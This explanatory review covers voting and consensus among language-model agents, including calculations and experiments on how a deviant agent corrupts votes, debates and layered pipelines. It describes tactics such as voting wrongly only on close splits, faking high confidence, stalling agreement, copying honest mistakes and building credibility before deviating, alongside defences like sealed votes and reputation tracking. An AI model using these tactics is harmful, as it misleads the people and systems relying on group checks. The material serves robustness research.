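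*Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts how many solutions contain each step instead of asking a judge to choose between them. Four open models each write three solutions without seeing the others. Another model lists the steps of each solution and records which earlier steps support them. A program then groups steps with similar wording, and the model that listed the steps checks whether they make the same claim. In the resulting graph, a step may have several alternative sets of premises.

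The weight of a basic fact is the share of solutions that state it. Any other step $c$ gets the weight

$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_h \phi(h),$$

where $\alpha(c)$ is the share of solutions that contain the step and $\phi(h)$ is the average weight of the steps in premise set $h$. If eight of 12 solutions contain a step, and its best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is about 0.33. The final answer is treated as the last step, and the answer with the highest weight wins.

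Suppose two answers get six votes each, so $\alpha$ is 0.5 for both. If the best premises for one have an average weight of 0.6 and those for the other 0.3, the first answer wins by 0.30 to 0.15. The method also picked the right answer to a real question about US tax law on which the solutions split six to six. Both sides started from the same facts, but the wrong side relied on a miscalculation of 28% of $33,217 that only two solutions contained.

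Over seven benchmarks, it was barely more accurate than a majority vote on the same 12 solutions:

| Run | Reasoning Consensus | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| First seed | 69.9% | 68.9% |
| Second seed | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| Third seed | 68.7% | 68.7% |

Across the three runs, the method corrected 110 wrong votes and made 91 right ones wrong, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly all of the net gain came from tied votes, which made up 5.3% of the cases. The method was right on 49.4% of these, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. It used 4.1 times as many tokens as the vote.

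The method favours answers that agents reach by the same route, so it can penalise a correct answer that has several good arguments. On a logic test where the possible answers are true, false and uncertain, it overturned nine correct votes for "uncertain" and gained only one. Parulekar and colleagues suggest that there are many ways to argue for uncertainty, so fewer steps match across solutions.

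The researchers acknowledge that repetition also adds weight to a mistake, just as it does to a correct claim. One tax question asks whether Alice is related to Bob under a rule that covers the taxpayer's nieces and nephews. Alice is the daughter of Bob's brother, so the answer is yes, but eight of the 12 solutions treated Alice as the taxpayer and answered no. The vote and the graph both led to the wrong answer, although a reader could still find the correct argument in the graph.

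That may be the method's main use. In a test, 18 students identified the main reasoning and the point of disagreement about as accurately from graphs as from the original solutions with a vote count. They took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with graphs and 5.1 minutes with the full solutions.

### Mistakes in matching the steps

Comparing the steps within solutions, like step-level voting, depends on recognising when two steps match. Two calculations may use nearly the same words but different numbers. If a program treats them as the same step, it counts support for one as support for the other.

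Errors of this kind cancelled the advantage of Reasoning Consensus over majority voting, which scored 68.9% in the first run. Reasoning Consensus scored 69.9%, but its accuracy fell to 68.3% when a smaller model extracted and matched the steps, and to 67.5% when the program merged steps by similarity alone. Even in the full version, human reviewers agreed with only 83% of the merges they checked, and with 98% of the decisions to keep steps apart.

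In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide another way to see how far correct solutions share their steps. They collected five models' correct solutions to mathematics problems and kept the problems with at least three. GPT-5.2 then picked out intermediate results that the solutions shared, such as the value of an unknown or a simplified equation. The benchmark has 5,577 problems, with an average of 6.8 such results each. A program checks new solutions for these results by comparing numbers and formulas.

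Strong models often reached the right answer without including all of these results in their solutions. On the test problems, four models answered 92% to 95% correctly, but their solutions contained only 68% to 86% of the shared results. GPT-5.2, which had selected the results, included the highest share. DeepSeek-V4-pro, which had no part in building the benchmark, answered 95% correctly and included 74% of the results. Some results may be missing because the models solved the problems differently, and others because the program failed to match their notation.

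A missing result is therefore only weak evidence of an error. When a random correct solution from DeepSeek-V4-pro is compared with a random wrong one, the correct one contains the larger share of results about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no connection. People who selected key results for a sample of problems agreed with the automatic selection 62% of the time, although it included 90.5% of the results they chose.

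Yan and colleagues built the benchmark to reward partial progress during training, when the right answers are known. During a vote, a program doesn't have those answers, so it could only look for results that the most popular solutions share. Those results would include any mistake the solutions repeat.

### When the judge shares the mistake

An auditor or verifier can correct a shared mistake only if it doesn't make the same mistake. In Krishnamaneni's model, the gains from checking depend on a verifier that remains 98% accurate during shared failures. If the verifier is always wrong during those failures, checking every case raises the overall error from 11.57% to 11.80%. Checking only the 5–4 splits still lowers the error to 10.39%, but almost entirely by correcting ordinary errors.

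AgentAuditor is exposed to this risk because its auditor normally belongs to the same model family as the agents. Its results on problems where only a minority of agents were correct show that the auditor can detect some errors that most agents made. But at least one agent avoided those errors, so they are probably easier to detect than errors that all the agents share.

A judge from another model family may not solve this, because errors are also correlated between families. A safer check would use something other than a model's opinion, such as the original document, a code test or a calculator. Parulekar and colleagues suggest checking the steps with the most weight this way where possible. In the tied tax case, a calculator could have settled the disputed 28% of $33,217, regardless of how many solutions got it wrong.

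## What one deviant agent can change: a calculation

Honest agents err by accident, but a deviant agent may vote for a wrong result every time. The percentages below compare the harm under each kind of vote in the earlier example of 100 steps that all have to be right. They are calculated, not measured, on the assumptions that honest agents get each step right 99% of the time and err independently, that all wrong votes go to the same result, and that a group that accepts a wrong state never recovers. Real agents often err together, which would lower the figures for step voting.

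The assumption that wrong votes all go to the same answer is pessimistic, but *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation* (Brun, Edwards and colleagues, 2011) also made it, for networks of untrusted volunteer computers. In its model, malicious machines collude on one wrong result. They also have access to the wrong results returned by machines that are merely faulty, so they can return the same ones.

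### Three voters

With three honest agents, as calculated earlier, step voting succeeds about 97% of the time and answer voting about 30%.

If one of the three agents always votes wrongly, step voting succeeds only if both honest agents are right at every step, because one honest error plus the deviant's vote makes a wrong majority. The probability of this is $(0.99^2)^{100}$. In answer voting, both honest agents need a flawless chain, which has probability $(0.99^{100})^2$. The two probabilities are equal, at about 0.13.

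The deviant can't win the vote on a step by itself. It needs one of the two honest agents to make a mistake, and together they average two mistakes per run across 200 judgments. If the third agent were honest too, the other two agents would outvote nearly all of those mistakes. So three voters are enough to correct accidental mistakes, but they give almost no protection against a deviant, whether they vote on each step or on the final answer.

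### Five voters

With four honest agents and one deviant, a result needs three honest votes to win. Step voting succeeds with probability

$$(0.99^4 + 4 \times 0.99^3 \times 0.01)^{100} \approx 0.94,$$

and answer voting, where $q = 0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$ is one honest agent's chance of a flawless chain, with probability

$$q^4 + 4q^3(1-q) \approx 0.14.$$

The same method gives the other rows of the table:

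| Voters | Deviants among them | Step voting | Answer voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 97.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1 | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 0 | 99.9% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 1 | 94.2% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 2 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 1 | 99.8% | 13.6% |

With five voters, one deviant can get a wrong step accepted only if two honest agents err on that step, which is rare. In answer voting, the two honest agents can err on different steps and both reach a wrong answer. Step voting and answer voting are equally reliable only when the deviants are one short of a majority, because then every honest agent must get every step right.

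Among five voters, one deviant lowers the success rate by about 6 percentage points under step voting and 12 under answer voting. But the failure rate grows proportionally more under step voting, where it rises almost 60-fold, from 0.1% to 5.8%, while answer voting already failed most of the time without the deviant.

Requiring four of the five votes for a result, and voting again whenever no result gets them, protects step voting further. The deviant could then get a wrong result accepted only if three honest agents erred together. The success rate rises from 94.2% to 99.96%, and only about 4% of votes end without a decision. But two deviants could block every vote, since only three honest agents would remain.

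Strict rules also work badly when honest agents often err and nobody repeats the vote. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose members vote on separate segments of a model's reasoning. In one example, each of five human auditors has a 10% chance of being malicious and otherwise errs 30% of the time. The paper's formula gives a 39% chance that at least four of the five vote correctly and a 73% chance that at least three do.

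### When wrong answers differ

The 14% for answer voting assumes that honest agents who fail all reach the same wrong answer. Suppose instead that every wrong answer is different and the deviant votes without seeing the others. Two matching right answers are then enough to win. At least two of the four honest agents are right with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^4 - 4q(1-q)^3 \approx 0.47.$$

This counts ties as failures, and breaking them at random would raise the figure to 54%. Step voting also gains, from 94.2% to 99.96%.

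A deviant that sees the other answers can undo some of this by copying an honest agent's mistake. If two honest agents are right and the other two give different wrong answers, the deviant's vote turns a win for the right answer into a tie. If ties count as failures, the success rate of answer voting among five agents falls from 47% back to 14%. Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, treat an attacker who knows all the honest responses as an upper bound on the threat, and one who sees only its own agents' responses as the more practical case.

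More voters can make up for that knowledge if the honest agents' wrong answers differ. With 24 honest agents and one deviant that sees everything, at least three honest agents are right 99.8% of the time, which is enough to outvote any wrong answer. If all the wrong answers coincide, the same 25 voters choose the right answer only 6% of the time. In answer voting, whether honest agents make the same mistake therefore matters far more than the deviant's single vote.

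Wrong answers cannot spread out in this way when a question has only two possible answers. Brun and colleagues compare asking whether $2^2 = 4$ with asking for the value of $2^2$. Everyone who gets the first question wrong says "no", while wrong answers to the second can be any number other than 4. On a yes-or-no question, a deviant agent can therefore vote the same way as the honest agents who are mistaken without seeing their votes.

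### A margin instead of a majority

First-to-ahead-by-$k$ voting, the rule from the million-move puzzle run, responds to a deviant by taking more votes. Suppose the program draws each vote at random from five agents, one of them deviant, and honest agents are right 99.9% of the time. Any given vote is then right with probability $0.8 \times 0.999 = 0.7992$. For a 95% chance of getting all 1,048,575 steps right, the formula from that run gives

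$$k_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(0.95^{-1/1{,}048{,}575}-1)}{\ln(0.2008/0.7992)} \right\rceil = \lceil 12.19 \rceil = 13,$$

and the average number of votes per step is about $13/(2 \times 0.7992 - 1) \approx 21.7$. Without the deviant, a margin of three and about three votes are enough. Other shares of deviant votes give:

| Share of votes from deviants | Margin needed | Votes per step |
|---|---|---|
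| None | 3 | 3.0 |
| One tenth | 8 | 10.0 |
| One fifth | 13 | 21.7 |
| One third | 25 | 75 |
| Two fifths | 42 | 211 |
| Half | no margin is enough | – |

The old margin of three would be far too small. If a deviant cast a fifth of the votes, the group would accept a wrong result on about one step in 64.

The rule was designed for conditions like these. Brun and colleagues derived the same formulas for reliability and the average number of executions, and tested the rule on 200 networked computers set to return wrong results 30% of the time. They calculate that if machines are right 70% of the time, a margin of four gives 97% reliability with an average of 9.4 executions per task. A majority vote needs 19 executions for the same reliability.

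Most of the extra votes in the five-agent case are needed because the program draws voters at random. In 0.8% of steps, the first three draws all pick the deviant, which is enough to win with a margin of three. This can't happen if every agent has to vote once, in random order, before anyone votes again. A margin of three would then give about a 53% chance of finishing the whole puzzle, and a margin of four about 99.9%, with roughly six votes per step instead of 22. But the program must be able to tell the agents apart, because an agent that could take part under several names would get several votes. Brun and colleagues note that malicious machines with a bad reputation can return under a new identity.

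A deviant can also do damage by prolonging a vote it can't win. If it supplies half of the votes, the right result's lead stops growing on average, and voting on some steps may continue almost indefinitely. A program therefore needs to limit the votes per step and specify what happens at the limit. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), deviants in groups of language models mostly prevented agreement rather than steering it.

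### A seat on every step or on a few

The calculations so far assume that the deviant sits on every committee, as it would in a system where the same models handle the whole task. Wang and colleagues describe systems in which a manager assigns different parts of a task to different groups, and only some groups contain a malicious agent. If a deviant sits on a three-member committee for just one of the 100 steps, the run succeeds 95% of the time. The success rate falls to 88% with five such steps and to 80% with ten.

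Choosing a new committee at random for every step sounds like a good defence, but it can lower the average success rate. Take a pool of 15 agents, one of them deviant, and committees of three. If the group keeps one committee throughout, there is a 20% chance that the deviant is on it, and the run succeeds

$$0.8 \times 97.1\% + 0.2 \times 13.4\% \approx 80\%$$

of the time. If the program draws a new committee for each step, the deviant sits on about 20 of them in almost every run, and the success rate is only 66%. One wrong step ruins a run, so it is better on average to have a fifth of the runs badly exposed than all of them moderately exposed. Committees of five make the question unimportant, since either method then succeeds about 98% of the time.

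The same issue arises with many deviants in a large pool. *Probabilistic Byzantine Tolerance for Cloud Computing* gives an example in which each machine independently has a 10% chance of returning a false result. The chance that four machines all return the same false result is then at most 0.01% for one task. But if a program draws four new machines for each of 100 steps, the chance that this happens at least once can reach about 1%.

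Still, drawing new committees helps in a way that the averages don't show, because someone who plants a deviant agent for one particular run can't be sure it will vote on the step they want to influence.

### Waiting for a close vote

When a deviant always votes wrongly, most of its votes don't change the result. Suppose it votes last in a group of three and can see the other two votes. It can vote correctly whenever the honest agents agree and side with the wrong one when they disagree, which happens on about two steps in 100. The run still succeeds only 13% of the time, the same as if the deviant always voted wrongly. In a group of five, it would need to vote wrongly only when the other four split two to two, which happens in about 6% of runs.

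This also weakens a convenient property of the margin rule. Brun and colleagues prove that a lead of 106 to 100 is as strong a sign of a right result as a lead of 6 to 0, because only the difference matters. Their proof assumes that each vote has the same probability of being right, whatever the count. If a deviant chooses its votes by looking at the count, a long and narrow contest may be a sign of its influence and deserves more suspicion than a unanimous vote.

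Sealed votes remove the advantage of voting last. In TRUST, each member first submits a coded fingerprint of its vote combined with a random number. Without the random number, others could work out the vote by trying both "pass" and "fail". Members reveal their votes only after the deadline for fingerprints, and a program checks each vote against its fingerprint. A deviant then has to decide when to vote wrongly before seeing the others' votes. If it picks ten of 100 steps blindly and otherwise behaves like an honest agent, a three-member group succeeds 80% of the time instead of 13%.

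But sealing doesn't help if the deviant can guess which steps are difficult. On a step that honest agents get right only 60% of the time, a majority vote of five honest agents is correct 68% of the time. Replacing one of them with a deviant lowers this to 48%. On a step they get right 99% of the time, the same replacement hardly matters. A deviant that runs the same model as the honest agents could find the hard steps by sampling each one several times in private.

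### A hundred votes and a hundred records

Step voting gives a permanent member 100 chances to do harm instead of one, and a single success is enough. But each vote also leaves a record that a program can compare with the accepted result.

An honest agent disagrees with the accepted result on about one step in 100, and it disagrees five or more times in only 0.3% of runs. An agent that always votes wrongly usually reaches five disagreements within the first five or six steps. If the program then replaces the deviant with an honest agent, a three-member group's chance of success rises from 13% to about 88%. A single vote on the final answer is much weaker evidence that an agent is deviant, because an honest agent gets the whole chain wrong 63% of the time. A program could compare agents over many tasks, but the deviant would have affected many final answers before the pattern became clear.

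Huang and colleagues use the record to update each human auditor's reputation after every segment. The new score is 90% of the old one, plus 0.1 if the vote matched the group's decision. An auditor who starts at 1 and always dissents falls to about 0.35 after ten segments. However, the rule rewards agreement with the group even when the group is wrong. A deviant that tips a close vote gains reputation, while the honest agent it outvoted loses some. A deviant can also vote correctly for a long time before it deviates, and Brun and colleagues warn that malicious machines can earn credibility this way.

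The record would be more useful if the program kept the losing votes as well as the winning ones. If a later check showed that an accepted result was wrong, we could use the votes to identify which agents had supported it. One such vote could be an honest mistake, but an agent that voted for most of the overturned results and was almost never wrong otherwise is worth investigating.

### Acting alone or counting the votes

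None of these protections help on a step that the deviant carries out alone. Five agents may agree on which button to press, but if the deviant is the one who presses it, it can press a different one. The chance of success is then zero, however good the voters are. A program can avoid this by carrying out the winning action itself, or by checking the resulting state before the next vote.

Answer voting has a different weakness if the agents act on real accounts during their separate runs. A deviant agent could send a payment before the answers are counted, and outvoting it wouldn't reverse the payment. Each agent therefore needs its own copy of the environment or must be limited to proposing actions. With step voting, the group can require a vote before any agent acts.

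The agent that counts the votes has the most power, since it can announce any result. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the coordinating agent in a debate also produced the final answer, and an attack on it turned every previously correct answer into a wrong one. Counting identical votes needs no judgment, so there is little reason to use a language model for it, and MAKER used ordinary code. When answers differ in wording and a model has to decide which ones match, several models could do the matching separately, so that one deviant could not decide the matches alone.

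## Experiments with deviant agents

Researchers have put deviant agents into final-answer votes, debates and layered groups of models, but apparently no published experiment has put one into a vote on each step. The success rates calculated above for step voting are therefore untested. The closest experiments let a deviant write part of the work that other agents build on.

A deviant can make the group return a wrong result, prevent it from returning any result, or persuade honest agents to change their votes. These harms need separate measurements because a deviant can lower the group's accuracy without persuading anyone, if its own wrong vote decides a close count. It can also persuade an honest agent without changing the group's result.

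### Deviants in a plain vote

In *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a plain vote lost little accuracy when a minority of the agents were deviants. Groups of five agents using the same model answered questions in mathematics, logic and tracking swapped objects. The researchers gave one to four of the agents a private hint recommending the same wrong answer. Averaged over five models and six benchmarks, the vote was right 90.8% of the time with one deviant, no worse than the 89.4% reported for groups with none. With two deviants it was right 86.1% of the time, and with three only 46.2%.

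These deviants were milder than the ones in the calculation, which always vote wrongly. Many agents ignored the hint. When all five received it, the group was still right about 32% of the time, and groups running on Qwen3-30B were right 63% of the time. A more forceful instruction produced the same general pattern, though the size of the drop depended on the model.

No method of counting votes can protect a group from both a minority of deviants and a small majority of them. Suppose three of five agents answer 12 and two answer 15. The group should return 12 if the three are honest and 15 if they are deviants. A rule that uses only the answers, and treats all agents and all answers alike, can't distinguish these cases. *The Consensus Trap* proves this for groups of any size.

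Even a minority can win if honest agents word the same answer differently, as with the correct programs that split the vote on code. *SMSR* (2026), a study of false claims planted in an agent's memory, describes this problem in an exact-match count over several runs of the agent. The misled runs all repeat the planted claim in similar words, while the other runs express "I don't know" in many different ways. Grouping the answers by meaning lowered the attack's success rate by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8%. The factor is rough because the researchers didn't repeat the exact-match count in the larger test that gave the 37.8% figure.

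### Persuasion in a debate

Debate gives a deviant a chance to change other agents' votes as well as cast its own. Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, had three agents debate for three rounds, one of them under instructions to argue for a wrong answer. They compared a majority vote in the first round with one in the last. The deviant backed the same answer in both, so any fall in accuracy must come from the other two agents changing theirs. The changes, in percentage points, were:

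| Model | Common misconceptions | General exams | Medical exams | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.6 | −6.0 | −5.6 | +8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | −25.6 | −29.6 | −20.0 | −22.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | −12.2 | −25.4 | −23.2 | −14.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | −9.2 | −23.2 | −11.8 | −9.4 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −16.6 | −8.6 | −9.0 | −10.6 |

Debate sometimes lowers accuracy even without a deviant, so something else may have caused part of these losses. But with GPT-3.5, the share of other agents that agreed with the deviant rose by 28 to 40 percentage points, which suggests that the deviant persuaded them. With GPT-4o, that share fell on all four tests. All five models are old now, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o suggests that stronger models may be harder to mislead.

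Longer debates didn't help. On the misconceptions, agents that had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back to the right one, even in debates of up to nine rounds. Larger groups scored higher overall but lost about as much accuracy between rounds as smaller ones. A warning that one agent might be trying to mislead the rest helped some models but not others.

Comparing accuracy before and after a debate misses some changes in agents' answers, because corrections cancel out new mistakes. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) therefore tracks each honest agent's changes separately and computes the share that end in a wrong answer. If honest agents change six answers from right to wrong and four from wrong to right, the number of right answers falls by only two, but 60% of the changes are harmful.

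Deviant agents rarely persuaded honest ones in a more recent test. In MADBench, Liu and colleagues had three of five agents promote the same wrong answer, and the attack controlled the final output 28.3% of the time. At most 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer gave it up, so most of the damage must have come from the deviants' own answers and how the system combined them. They note that deviants with better evidence might persuade more agents.

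False evidence seems to matter. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the faulty agents are benign but have received false information. Other agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer between 0.17 and 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 times for an ordinary peer's. This is partly because the misinformed agent disagreed more often and so had more chances to persuade others.

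With one misinformed agent among three, debate was never significantly better than a majority vote among agents with the same information, and on ethical questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. With two or three misinformed agents, debate beat the vote by up to 24 points for two of the models. *The Consensus Trap* found a similar reversal in groups of five, where debate scored 5.2 points lower than a plain vote with one or two deviants and 4.0 points higher with three or four.

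One explanation is that discussion gives a minority more influence, which hurts when the minority is wrong and helps when it is right. This can't fully explain the results, because debate also helped when all three agents were misinformed and there was no honest minority. Perhaps a second look made some of them doubt what they had read.

### Groups that never decide

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer asked groups of agents running on Qwen3 models to agree on a number between 0 and 50. Each honest agent started with a random number, and no number was better than any other. In every round the agents proposed numbers, gave reasons, read each other's proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds of the group voted to stop, or after 50 rounds with no result. An agreement was valid if all the honest agents held the same number and one of them had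 started with it.

Only 41.6% of 600 runs without deviants ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B reached it in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Mentioning that deviants might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though none were.

The researchers then added one to four deviants to a group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents and ran each combination 25 times. Valid agreement became less common, mostly because the groups ran out of time. They rarely stopped on an invalid result.

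The experimental design partly explains this pattern. The deviants were told that a missed deadline counted as a win, so they had a reason to stall. The two-thirds rule also made stalling easy. If one deviant in a group of nine refuses to stop, six of the eight honest agents have to vote for stopping. With four deviants in a group of twelve, all eight honest agents have to, so one who hesitates can block the decision.

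A plain count of votes doesn't need anyone's consent to stop, so a deviant couldn't delay it by arguing, but deviants could easily produce a wrong result in this game. If the honest agents just submitted their starting numbers, all eight would be different about 56% of the time, and two deviants naming the same number would then win. When a question has a right answer, honest agents often agree on it before they talk, so the experiment can't show how accurate a plain count would be on a reasoning task.

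If each agreement succeeded 67.4% of the time, independently of the others, ten in a row would succeed only about 2% of the time. This is a good reason not to make agents negotiate every step of a long task.

Deviant agents can also stall systems in which one agent leads. The leader proposes an answer, the others accept or reject it, and after a rejection the group tries again. Jo and Park (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, simulated two such systems in the worst case, where the deviants lead one after another, and found that the delay grew almost in proportion to the number of deviants. Their own system, DecentLLMs, has no leader and took about 221 seconds regardless of the number of deviants.

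### Corrupting work that others build on

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested deviant agents in a layered group. Three agents answer the question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model combines the improved answers into one response. The second layer builds on the first, as later steps build on earlier ones in step-by-step reasoning, but the agents don't vote between layers.

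On a set of 805 open questions, a judge model preferred the group's responses to those of a reference model 49.2% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B, which wrote the group's final responses, scored 38.1% on its own. With one deviant agent in the second layer, the group's score fell to 37.9%, so a single deviant cancelled the whole gain from using seven agents.

The drop was larger on multiple-choice questions about long texts. The final model couldn't see the text, and without help Mixtral-8x22B answered 37.9% correctly. With advice from six honest agents, each of which had read a different part of the text, it answered 92.8% correctly. One deviant in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%. Leaving out the deviant's report, and with it that part of the text, raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, so nearly all of the damage came from the false argument rather than the missing information.

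One deviant did less harm when all six advisers had the whole text. These were the final model's scores, in percent, with the more aggressive of two kinds of deviant, which argued against the right answer as well as for a wrong one:

| Final model | No deviant | One deviant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2 | 71.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4 | 87.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0 | 91.8 |

In each case, two of the three reports that reached the final model were honest. The researchers had given the honest agents the right answer, so a vote among the three would have returned it two to one. But the researchers had told the agents to argue for an answer without naming it, and the final model had to judge the arguments. The dishonest report often misled it, even though the other two contradicted that report.

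Accuracy also depended on which layer the deviants were in. Three aggressive deviants in the second layer lowered accuracy with Llama-3.1-70B to 64.2%, while three in the first layer lowered it to 23.2%. When the deviants were in the first layer, the final model received reports only from honest agents that had access to the text and had the right answer. But those agents had read the deviants' false arguments and included them in their own reports. Deviants in the second layer did less harm when they read honest reports than when the researchers withheld those reports.

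That result counts against any system that passes intermediate work along without checking it. It is weaker evidence about step voting, because every agent in the first layer was deviant and no vote within that layer could have helped.

*The Consensus Trap* comes closer to step-level work. In the method it proposes, five agents take turns writing the same solution, each adding up to 100 tokens to the exact text left by the previous agent. The group produces five solutions this way and votes on their answers. This might be much more fragile than voting on separate solutions, because a deviant can put an error into the shared text without winning a vote.

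With one deviant agent among five, the method was right 90.8% of the time, the same as the plain vote. With two deviants, it scored 86.3%, almost the same as the plain vote. With three, it scored 74.2% against the plain vote's 46.2%, and with four, 57.4% against 35.2%.

The probable reason is that honest agents could see the error and correct it in the next passage. In a smaller test on 32 questions, with three deviants in each group, the researchers measured how each passage changed the odds of the right answer against the planted one. An honest agent's passage raised the log odds by 0.35 on average, while a deviant's lowered them by only 0.05. Despite their hint, the deviants seem to have partly followed the reasoning already written.

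Agents that vote on puzzle moves don't have the same chance to correct errors, because they never see the earlier reasoning. But a deviant would have to win a vote to do any damage, which the deviants in *The Consensus Trap* never had to do.

### Removing the report that stands out

Wolf and colleagues also tested defences for their layered group. The best one on the questions about texts converts the three second-layer reports into numerical representations of their meaning, sorts these into two clusters and discards the smaller cluster. This raised accuracy from 44% to 82%, compared with 92% when all agents were honest. On the open questions, it restored the full score. The method works only if deviants are a minority and honest reports resemble one another more than they resemble deviant ones.

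Another defence ran the final model on every possible selection of one or more of the three reports and took a vote over its answers. It reached only 61%, perhaps because four of the seven selections included the deviant's report, so the deviant could influence most of the votes. Running the final model on each report separately would have let the deviant influence only one vote in three.

### Trusting the most confident agent

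Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, give more weight to confident agents. Each agent first adopts the answer of any more confident neighbour. The group then returns the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. They report that this works when six of seven agents are deviant.

These deviants, however, were weaker models, such as GPT-3.5-turbo beside one GPT-4o-mini, and were not trying to mislead anyone. The researchers tested the agents on ten problems per task, chosen because weaker models tended to fail them. When agents stated their confidence and could all communicate, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 70% to 90%. A starting average of 70% means the six "deviants" were right at least 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, a plain vote would have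 been right on about 88% of such problems.

On questions about safe and unsafe requests, stated confidence raised accuracy only from 25.7% to 30.0%. A second version estimated confidence from the models' internal activity and reached 100% on both tasks. This result is more impressive because the weak models there started out wrong nearly every time. But the method requires access to the internals of every agent's model, which a real attacker is unlikely to provide.

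Stated confidence is easy to fake. If six honest agents give the right answer with an average confidence of 0.9 and one deviant claims 1.0 for a wrong answer, the wrong answer wins, and the honest agents may adopt it in the first stage. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* and proposed a protocol that does not use agents' claims about themselves.

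In the protocol, each agent scores the answers it receives, discards those that score lower than its own, starting from the lowest and up to a fixed limit, and revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds. In groups of seven, the limit was three. If no more than three neighbours are unreliable, every remaining answer scores at least as high as some reliable agent's answer.

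The next table gives the average accuracy of the strong honest agents before and after they communicated, in groups where every agent could reach every other. The first three groups had four strong agents, two weaker ones and one deviant. The last group had four strong agents and three deviants.

| Test | Strong model | Stated confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 100 problems | GPT-4o-mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
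| Common sense, 30 questions | GPT-5 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT 2025 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

One falsely confident agent was thus enough to ruin the performance of a group of mostly capable models. The new protocol prevented this, but in these four tests the strong agents did no better with it than alone. In a larger test of small models on 500 mathematics problems, the protocol raised their accuracy from 68% to 72%.

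Lee and colleagues don't compare the protocol with a plain vote on the first answers. In the test with GPT-5.6-sol, a plain vote would have been right on every problem, by four votes to three, while the protocol's final vote was right on 93.3%. With seven agents and six rounds, the protocol also takes 91 model calls, compared with seven for a plain vote. The protocol may be more useful when no central program can count the votes, the situation it was designed for.

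The protocol's other weakness is that it relies on agents to recognise a good answer. An agent that is confidently wrong may give correct answers low scores, discard them and keep its mistake. The researchers identify this as a likely way for it to fail.

### Quorums and panels of judges

Some systems accept a result only if at least two-thirds of the agents vote for it. For example, a group of seven agents with at most two deviants would require five votes. Any two sets of five voters share at least three agents, so at least one honest agent belongs to both. Since an honest agent doesn't vote for two conflicting results, the group can't accept both. *A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) applies this argument to votes with different weights. This guarantees that honest agents end up with the same result, but that result can still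 be wrong if they share a mistake.

DecentLLMs replaces voting with scoring by evaluator agents. Several worker agents answer the question separately, and the evaluators score every answer from 0 to 20 on each of five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The system combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of a few extreme ones, and returns the answer with the highest combined score. It answered 71% of 100 exam questions correctly, compared with 64% for a two-thirds quorum and 50% for a simple majority.

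But Jo and Park did not run the two quorum systems. They assumed that an agent supports the leader's answer if it is better than the agent's own, and then gave the leader the worst answer that could still pass. With nine workers, that is the fourth-best answer under the two-thirds rule and the fifth-best under the majority rule. They therefore compared the top-ranked answer with two lower-ranked ones. A better answer from the leader would also have passed, so the quorum systems could have done better than these figures.

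The comparison also leaves out a plain vote over the workers' answers, and Jo and Park don't describe any deviant agents in it. The evaluators, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, were much stronger than the workers, which were open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Some of the 71% probably reflects the evaluators' own knowledge of the questions.

Jo and Park tested the panel on a single question by adding deviant evaluators to eight honest ones. The deviant evaluators gave full marks to the one deviant worker and zero to every other worker. DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six deviant evaluators but chose the deviant worker's answer with seven, even though seven of fifteen is still a minority.

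The geometric median combines the evaluators' scores on the five criteria by finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of those scores. An honest majority prevents dishonest evaluators from moving that point arbitrarily far, but they can still move it far enough to change the ranking when honest evaluators disagree.

In this example, an ordinary median of each answer's total scores would still have favored a correct answer with seven deviants. If eight evaluators are honest and seven deviants give correct answers zero and the deviant's answer full marks, the median is the lowest honest score for a correct answer (66 out of 100 for the best ones) and the highest honest score for the deviant's answer (39). The ordinary median can also fail if even one honest evaluator badly underrates the right answer or overrates the wrong one.
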